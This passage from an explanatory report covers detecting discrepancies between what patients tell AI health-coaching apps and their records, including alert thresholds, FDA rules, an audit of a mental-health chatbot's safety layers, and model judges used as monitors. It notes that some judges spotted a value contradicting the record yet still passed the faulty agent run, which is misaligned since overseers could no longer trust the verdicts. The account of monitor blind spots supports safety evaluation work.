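| 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 12 |
| None | 100 | 24 |

The detector helps in every row. But if the other checks at a service with careful nurses catch 90% of dangers before the detector is introduced, and only 50% afterwards because the nurses rely on it, the number of dangers left rises from 10 to 12. The service would do worse than before if the other checks caught less than about 59%. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because a vague remark that the detector misses is also easy for a nurse to miss.

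This condition matters most where a clinic already asks patients about their drugs and hopes a detector will save the time spent asking. It doesn't matter for a service with no other checks, where even a mediocre detector is an improvement.

In one Google study, physicians watched every chat while a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). They never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. If the hospital had withdrawn the physicians because there were no safety stops, it would have lost those corrections and additions. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

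Few coaching services could afford a physician for every chat, but they could still run the cheapest checks whether or not the detector has raised a flag. For example, they could ask about blood thinners after every head injury, and about any drugs the patient has stopped taking before every move to a harder exercise plan.

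## Setting alert thresholds and checking for missed flags in use

A detector that raises flags on weaker evidence misses fewer dangers but gives clinicians more false alarms to read. The developer has to decide how likely a danger must be before the detector flags it, and who should receive the flag. Once patients are using the service, the developer also has to find out what the detector is missing.

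### How likely a danger must be

Suppose a patient's remark has probability p of pointing to a real danger. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a correct flag always prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

```
cost of flagging      = (1 − p) × F
cost of not flagging  = p × M

flag when  (1 − p) × F < p × M,  which means  p > F / (F + M)
```

If a missed discrepancy is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold is 9% if a miss is 10 times as harmful, and 0.2% if it is 500 times as harmful.

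For flags right at the 2% threshold, a clinician would read 50 false alarms for every real danger. If each false alarm takes a nurse five minutes, choosing this threshold means being willing to spend up to about four hours of a nurse's time to catch one danger. Most misses injure nobody, which lowers the average harm of a miss, but many people would still accept more than four hours of extra reading to learn that a man with heart disease had stopped his metoprolol.

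Clinicians also ignore some correct flags. If a is the chance that a correct flag leads to action, flagging prevents only a share of the cost of a miss, and the threshold rises:

```
flag when  p > F / (F + a × M)
```

With the same ratio of 1 to 50 and a one-in-five chance that someone acts on a flag, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. The better remedy is usually to raise that chance, for instance by sending fewer and clearer flags.

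The rule also needs a realistic value for p, which current detectors don't supply. The Verily detector gives each result a confidence score, but the score seems to describe how sure the model is of its classification, not how likely the patient is to be harmed. Models can also give scores that don't measure what the prompt requested. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, prompted six models for the probability that an action was unsafe, and they often gave high numbers to actions they had just labeled safe.

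A developer can estimate p from past flags instead. Clinicians would judge which of a few hundred flags were dangerous, and the developer would calculate the dangerous share in each group, such as contradictions about blood thinners or information gaps about supplements. If 6 of 100 flags about blood thinners were dangerous, p for new flags of that kind would be about 6%, which is above a 2% threshold.

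### Workload and ignored alerts

In the 432 real coaching sessions, the Verily detector reported about 187 information gaps, which is 0.43 per session, or about seven per patient over a programme that seems to have lasted eight weeks. At that rate, a nurse responsible for 200 such patients would receive about 36 flags every working day.

At the same rate, the hypothetical service with 10,000 sessions would produce about 4,300 flags. If 100 sessions contain a danger and the detector flags 76 of them, fewer than 2% of the flags concern a danger. At a ratio of 1 to 50, the average flag would not quite justify a clinician's time, although some groups of flags would. Most of the other flags would still be correct, such as one for a new supplement, which belongs in the record but doesn't require interrupting a doctor. The rate may also be lower when the detector checks real patients' records instead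 of simulated ones.

Software that warns clinicians when two drugs may interact has long produced too many alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An override can be reasonable if the doctor already knows about the interaction and has a plan for it. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so it is unclear how many of the ignored warnings mattered. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

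False alarms can also get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, so that they overlook warnings that could have prevented harm, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

Some alerts do better. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned clinicians prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. The clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) for other patients. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again.

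Doctors usually wouldn't know that a patient had stopped taking a heart drug, so they might take a flag about it more seriously than a familiar drug interaction warning. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians act on flags from a discrepancy detector.

### Four routes for a flag

A service can respond to a flag in four main ways:

| Route | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
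| Stop the conversation and send the patient to care | Harm could come within hours | A head injury in a woman who mentions Eliquis | A false alarm can mean a needless trip to hospital |
| Ask the patient | The remark is unclear | "Which of your morning tablets did you stop?" | The patient may be mistaken or not reply |
| Alert a clinician | A prescriber needs to act within days | Stopped metoprolol | Alerts pile up, and nobody may read them at night |
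| Log it for the next visit | Waiting is safe | A new vitamin D supplement | A danger with too low a grade waits for months |

Pugh and colleagues mention versions of all four but tested none of them. They say that whether to alert a clinician or ask the patient is an open question for studies of real use.

Each route needs its own threshold because false alarms are more burdensome on some routes than on others. If a needless question to the patient is a fifth as burdensome as a needless alert to a clinician, the ratio of 1 to 50 becomes 1 to 250, and the threshold for asking falls to 0.4%. This assumes that a question prevents as much harm as an alert, which it often doesn't, since the patient may still need a doctor. But a question can be an easy way to sort flags before a clinician sees them. For example, the man who stopped one of his three morning tablets could read the name off the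 box, and his doctor would then know which drug he had stopped.

Some flags should stay open whatever the patient answers. The man with the peanut allergy said he wasn't allergic to anything major, and he would probably say so again if the app asked whether he had any allergies. A more specific question would work better, such as whether a doctor has told him the peanut allergy in his record is gone. Unless he can confirm that, the service should treat the allergy as real and leave the correction to a clinician.

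While a flag is open, the assistant also has to avoid advice that depends on the disputed fact. If the app starts the patient on uphill intervals before the doctor has read the alert about the stopped metoprolol, the alert does little good.

### US device rules

The choice of route can affect whether US law treats the software as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria, one of which excludes programs that analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software also has to support the clinician's decision instead of driving it, and let the clinician understand the reasons for its output. Software whose flags cite the record entry and quote the patient might qualify.

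The rules differ for software that advises patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients or caregivers. The CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for these users as "generally device territory". An app that uses a finding to advise the patient could therefore be covered by the device rules, even if software that sends the same finding to a doctor is not.

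In *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises makers who want their products treated as low-risk wellness products to avoid features that could imply diagnosis or medical management. It would be hard for a coaching app to stay within that limit if it warned users about stopping a heart drug.

The rules for these tools may change, as the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, with questions about how to assess their risks and monitor them after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. By that standard, logging a flag for a clinician would probably count as less risky than telling a patient to stay at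 home. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Why misses stay hidden

If clinicians review only flagged sessions, they could learn that 95% of the flags were correct and still not know how many dangers the system missed.

The obvious remedy is to review some unflagged sessions at random, but misses are rare enough to escape a small sample. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions have a flag and the other 9,000 contain the 24 misses estimated earlier. The chance that a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions contains none of them is:

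```
(1 − 24/9,000)^300 = 45%
```

Finding no misses in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the detector works. When reviewers find none in n sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 300 sessions the limit is 1%, or 90 misses among the 9,000. If the detector had caught 76 dangers, its recall could be as low as 46%. Reviewers would need to read about 1,120 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 24 misses, which would take more than 90 hours at five minutes per session.

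Reviewers can do much better by concentrating on the sessions most likely to contain a miss. These might be sessions where the patient uses words such as "stopped", "ran out" or "allergic", or where the record lists a blood thinner, insulin or a severe allergy. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged sessions meet such a rule and contain 18 of the 24 misses:

| Group | Sessions | Misses | Reviewed | Chance of finding none |
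|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 18 | 200 | 3% |
| All others | 8,000 | 6 | 100 | 93% |
| Both | 9,000 | 24 | 300 | 2.5% |

With the same 300 reviews, the developer would now find at least one miss 97.5% of the time. To estimate the total, the developer multiplies the misses found in the higher-risk group by five, because reviewers read one in five of those sessions, and the misses found in the other group by 80. Reviewers read too few sessions from the other group for a precise estimate, but they can find kinds of danger that the risk rule doesn't cover.

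### An audit of 20,000 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did a similar search on a large scale, auditing Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for conversations about suicide or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Ash has two layers of protection. The main model talks with the user and is trained to give crisis resources, such as the 988 hotline, when it recognises a risk. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The researchers wanted to know how often both layers failed.

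The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge screened every session four times. If the judge flagged a session that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one flag in four runs was enough to send a session to the psychologists. This produced too many false alarms to keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

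| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Main model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 sessions with a confirmed risk. It found at most 85% of the risky sessions among those the judge had flagged, a figure that assumes all 456 of its detections were correct. But the main model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, so only three got through both layers. All three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but the model gave no hotline. In the third, the model calmed the user without giving resources, although it had given them a week earlier.

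Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 sessions the judge flagged, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of them. The rate among sessions with a real risk would be 0.6%, or higher if some of the classifier's detections were wrong.

The stricter threshold in December seems to have missed few complete failures. In September, the judge flagged 318 sessions in only one or two of its four runs, and none of these turned out to be a complete failure. All three complete failures were in sessions it flagged in at least three runs.

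### What the screening could miss

The psychologists would not have seen a session that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged. To check for missed risks, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 sessions at random from the 20,000 and had clinicians review them without seeing the software's results. Six contained a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the main model had given crisis resources in each.

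This check is the most valuable part of the design, but it had only six cases, the same number as for allergies in the Verily test. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%. The researchers also report, using the rule of three, that complete failures occurred in at most 0.5% of sessions, which would be 100 of the 20,000. Since 1% of the sample contained a risk, about 200 of the 20,000 sessions probably did. The random sample alone therefore can't rule out that Ash failed in half of the sessions that contained a risk.

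The full audit makes such a high rate unlikely, provided that the judge and Ash don't miss the same conversations. Both could miss indirect language. One user set up a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and later used only the code, which the classifier missed but the main model interpreted correctly. The audit also didn't cover users who refused to share their data.

A developer could copy most of this design for a discrepancy detector. The main assistant might also act as a second layer, for example by asking about a stopped drug that the detector had missed. But discrepancies are harder to detect than talk of self-harm, which a reader can often recognise from the conversation alone. "A peanut butter bar sounds good" is alarming only to someone who knows about the patient's allergy, so both the judge and the reviewers would need the record.

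### Model judges and omissions

The wording of the judge's task also matters. The judge in the Ash audit looked for something present in the conversation. If a developer instead gives a judge the conversation, the record and the detector's flags and asks whether anything is missing, the judge has to detect an omission.

Fox and colleagues found that judges are bad at scoring flawed clinical notes below correct ones. Their benchmark pairs each flawed note with a correct twin. In the main test, the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and added or changed something in 202. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its twin, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

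Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or changed content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge gets a single note with no matching version to compare it with, and none of the designs was usable under that condition. The two that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the correct notes. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and letting software optimise the prompt didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues attribute it to omissions leaving the judge no text to check.

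Changing the task worked better. The model first lists the facts established in the consultation and then checks whether each one is in the note. Fox and colleagues tested this as a pipeline of separate steps and as a single prompt with more room for reasoning:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
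| Correct notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth of the pipeline's cost. But a reviewer who gets only a score has to reread the whole consultation, while one who gets "clindamycin allergy missing" can check it in seconds.

Both methods still miss most omissions, and they did especially badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline's rule caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. The single prompt's threshold also failed on notes from commercial AI scribes. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which included 44% of the real notes with no confirmed error. A developer would have to set a new threshold on the service's own data.

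*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for chatbots' answers to medical questions. The model judges were hardly better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read over 90% of all answers. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time. The three models in the study are fairly old or small, so a current model might do better.

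To apply the fact-listing method to a discrepancy detector, a judge would list everything the patient said about drugs, allergies, symptoms and diagnoses, compare each item with the record, and check whether the detector flagged every conflict. The judge should work from the original conversation, because the extracted memories alone would not show that the extractor had left out the peanut butter. No published study seems to have tested such a judge on missed discrepancies.

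Human reviewers miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether or not the errors were omissions. If reviewers noticed only a third of the misses in the sessions they read, they would find none in a simple random sample of 300 sessions 77% of the time, instead of 45%.

### Combining rules and judges

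Fixed rules can find some errors that model judges miss. Ghafouri tested both in November 2026 on AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated record system. She started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted fault, such as a tenfold dose or an order for the wrong patient. A rule-based checker and six open-weight models then judged them.

| Planted fault | Cases | Rules caught | Majority of judges caught |
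|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Tenfold dose error | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value from the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%). Adding more judges helped much less, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

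The 97% is probably too optimistic for real use. Ghafouri planted one clear fault at a time in short tasks, and the rules covered many of those faults. Her correct runs had all passed the rule checker already, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. The faults were also errors in an agent's actions, not conflicts between a patient's account and a record. Still, the pattern supports pairing a detector with simple rules, such as the search for allergy words described earlier.

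The judges' results depended heavily on the information they were given. With only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged more than half of the correct runs. With the agent's actions and the record's actual replies, they flagged 7% of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values. This is a reason to give a monitoring judge the conversation and the record but not the detector's justification, which could lead it to treat a missed conflict as harmless.

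A judge may detect a conflict and still dismiss it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run, and in nine the judge had identified a value that contradicted the record. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none. The study used rules rather than clinicians to set severity levels, but a tenfold overdose is dangerous either way.

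Ghafouri also calculated that if 1% of runs had faults, the same rate as in the hypothetical coaching service, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. This precision is poor, but it is well above the 2% threshold, so the warnings would be worth a clinician's time.

### A monitoring procedure

No single check covers everything, so a service with 10,000 sessions a month could combine several:

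1. Keep the full trail for every session, with the patient's consent: the conversation, the extracted memories, the version of the record, the detector's result and the model version. Include sessions without a flag. When a miss comes to light, the trail shows whether the extractor dropped the detail or the comparison failed.

2. Run planted cases through the live system every week, using test accounts so that nobody contacts a real patient. Include matched controls, and write extra cases for allergies, blood thinners and other dangers that are rare but serious. A few planted flags in the clinicians' queue would also show whether they still read what they receive.

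3. Review about 300 unflagged sessions a month, most of them from the higher-risk group. Two clinicians should read each session beside the record without knowing what the detector or a judge concluded. If they find a patient in danger, someone has to contact that patient the same day. The service should publish the number of misses with its confidence interval, because "none found" means little without the sample size.

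4. Collect incident reports from patients, clinicians and pharmacists, and search the earlier conversations after each one. Routine medication reconciliation is another good source. If a pharmacist discovers that a patient stopped a drug in March, and the patient had told the app so at the time, the detector missed it. These reports can't give a miss rate, because most misses never lead to one.

5. Retest before every change to the model, the prompts, the record summary or the speech recogniser. A newer model can find fewer discrepancies, as GPT-5.4 did in the Verily test. Telling a recall of 76% from one of 66% takes about 320 safety-critical cases per model if each model gets different cases, and usually fewer if both run the same ones. Clinicians should read every case that the old model caught and the new one missed before the switch.

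Developers can turn each confirmed miss into a new planted case, reworded to protect the patient. They will then adjust the prompts until the detector catches it, so they should measure recall on cases they never use for tuning.
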